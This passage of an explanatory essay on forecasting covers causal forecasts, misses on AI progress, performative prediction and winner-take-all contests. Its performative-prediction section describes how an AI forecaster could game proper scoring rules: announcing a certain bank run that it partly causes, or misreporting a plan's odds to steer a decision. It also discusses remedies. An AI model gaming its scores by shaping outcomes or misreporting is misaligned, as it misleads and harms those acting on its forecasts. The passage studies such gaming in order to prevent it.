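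To avoid this, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then can't infer anything about the wave from the mandate, and their forecasts become 48,000 deaths with it and 60,000 without. Nobody can settle such a question, because only one of the two scenarios will happen, so the researchers score the answers reciprocally. They had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate the effects of 13 American Covid policies in this way. The teams converged, and the researchers consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight. Because the scoring rewarded agreement, the convergence is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

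A second approach is to forecast every combination of the factors that matter. The table has only one such factor, the severity of the wave, so comparing deaths within each column gives the right answer. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person, but a model only needs more computing time. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome.

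FRI plans to measure causal forecasts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on, as many times as they like. Suppose a player wins 60 of 100 replays after signing a treaty and 45 of 100 without it. The treaty's estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, and 1,000 replays of each version would reduce the error to about 2. Researchers can then score a model's causal forecast against the estimated effect.

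Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both. That is plausible but uncertain, because Freeciv has fixed rules and a saved game contains every factor that could matter, whereas a forecaster of real policy can't be sure they have thought of them all.

### Events with no precedent

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score because few of the events happen. If a class of events has a true chance of 3%, it takes about 1,160 independent questions to show clearly that a forecaster who says 3% is better than one who says 1%. Unprecedented events also have no past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

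Forecasters have struggled most visibly with AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day.

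The 5% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.90, close to the maximum. It could still have been reasonable, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts come true one time in twenty. How much the miss should change a reader's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose the reader thought there was a 10% chance that forecasters were badly biased about AI, so that events they put at 5% really happen half the time. After the miss, that chance becomes

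(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

One wrong forecast can raise a suspicion to even odds, but it can't confirm it. The second proof doesn't change this calculation, because the question had already resolved yes in September.

Several misses in the same direction are more informative than a single miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted AI results that are now known.

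| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results weren't independent, since one mistaken assumption about the speed of AI progress could have caused every miss. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as correlated as possible, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, which is still fairly strong evidence of a bias. The organisers also chose these questions in 2022, before anyone knew which forecasts would fail. Alexander links to a long list of failed AI forecasts, but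 it leaves out the forecasts that were right.

The same forecasters greatly overestimated how far the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, so the bias doesn't extend to technology in general. Raising every forecast of technical progress would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

Whether a forecast missed can depend on the question's wording. A Metaculus (2024) question on the same subject requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude and released code, so his announcement alone wouldn't settle that question as yes. The version in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* also counts an AI that "substantially" assists, and the same proof clearly satisfies it. The Metaculus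 question had a median answer of December 2035, but its 17 forecasters together still gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

The 2022 tournament offers little support for getting around these problems by asking about many smaller milestones that settle sooner and trusting whoever does best on them. On the 38 questions that had settled, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction and other long-run dangers, so the most accurate forecasters didn't share a view that others could adopt.

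### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of a recession can make companies cut investment. Researchers call this performative prediction. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the event's chance stays the same whatever the forecaster reports, so it does not apply in these cases.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports q, the chance of a run becomes

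q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

For forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, the last term is zero, so the chance of a run equals the forecast. All three reports are honest, meaning that each is accurate once published. The table shows the expected Brier penalties for these three reports and two inaccurate ones.

| Reported chance of a run | Chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
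| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets the best expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast exaggerates the danger and also causes most of it. Even if the AI had to be honest, the score would give it no reason to prefer the forecast that would probably leave the bank safe over the one that would probably destroy it.

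A forecaster normally can't change the part of its expected penalty that comes from the event's own uncertainty. When its forecast affects the outcome, it can reduce that part by making the outcome more predictable, and the reduction can exceed the penalty added by a less accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule favors a dishonest report in some situations, even when only one honest report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest.

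The training studies described earlier mostly avoid the problem, because they reward forecasts of past events, which no forecast can influence. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model trained on history might learn to seek good scores in general, and then exploit its influence once people act on its forecasts. The evidence for this comes from theory and small simulations. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, the 2026 survey, lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need methods.

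One proposed remedy is to update the model as if its forecast had no influence. The developer trains the model towards the probability that resulted from its last forecast, then repeats the process. In the bank example, this always leads to an honest forecast, but which one depends on the starting forecast. A model that starts at 50% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. The model has no incentive to cause a run, but it may still settle on a forecast that causes one.

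Another remedy is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules under which the forecast with the best expected score is as close to honest as the designer wants, as long as the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. No proper rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, the stakes under these rules vary enormously between probabilities, so a model might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half.

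A third possibility is to forecast what will happen under each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large Covid outbreak above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and its absence always allows one, any single probability will be wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to the distancing that prevents the outbreak, while a lower one leaves the outbreak to happen. A forecast of an outbreak without distancing and none with it is correct whatever the government does.

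However, conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation because the forecaster can influence which condition comes true. Hudson repeats an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B. A forecaster who reports both chances honestly gets plan A chosen and has an expected log score of −0.69. A forecaster who instead claims that plan A has only a 20% chance gets plan B chosen and has an expected score of −0.56, because plan B's result is easier to predict. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false claim because nobody tries plan A.

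Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how far it beats the other. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards plan B, because plan B's outcome is easier for both to predict. For each plan, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster says 20% for plan A and the other honestly says 50%, the decision-maker chooses plan A, and the honest forecaster expects to win by 0.22. Hudson proves that honesty about the best plan is the only stable result when both forecasters know the true chances.

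In a simulation with eight possible actions, models trained without this competition became less accurate across the actions overall while scoring well on the ones chosen, and the users' results stopped improving early. Competing models stayed accurate, and competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. However, real forecasters have different information, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with language models on real decisions.

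### Contests that pay only the winner

Even when forecasts don't influence events, a proper score can fail to reward honest forecasts if only the best score wins a prize. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events, each with a true chance of 70%. If everyone says 70% throughout, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one person instead says 100% throughout, they beat the other 99 whenever at least nine events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. Exaggerating makes this person about fifteen times as likely to win, even though it raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.30 per question.

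A developer who cares only about first place on a leaderboard has the same incentive. Forecasters in Karger and colleagues' experiment had it too, because the experiment paid $100 to the five best forecasters in each scored group and nothing extra to the rest. The group scored against outcomes was therefore an imperfect standard for judging the reciprocal method.

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score. For contests that need a single winner, Witkowski and colleagues proposed another in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organisers hold a lottery for one point on each question, and the person with the most points at the end wins. With n entrants, each one's chance of getting the point is

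(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the example, an honest entrant has a 1% chance of each point, while someone who says 100% against honest rivals expects a score of 0.70 to their 0.79, and so has a 0.91% chance. Exaggeration no longer pays, because the chance of a point rises in direct proportion to the score. The proof of honesty requires that the result of one question tells forecasters nothing about the others. The lotteries also add luck, so the best forecaster is likely to win only if the contest has many questions.
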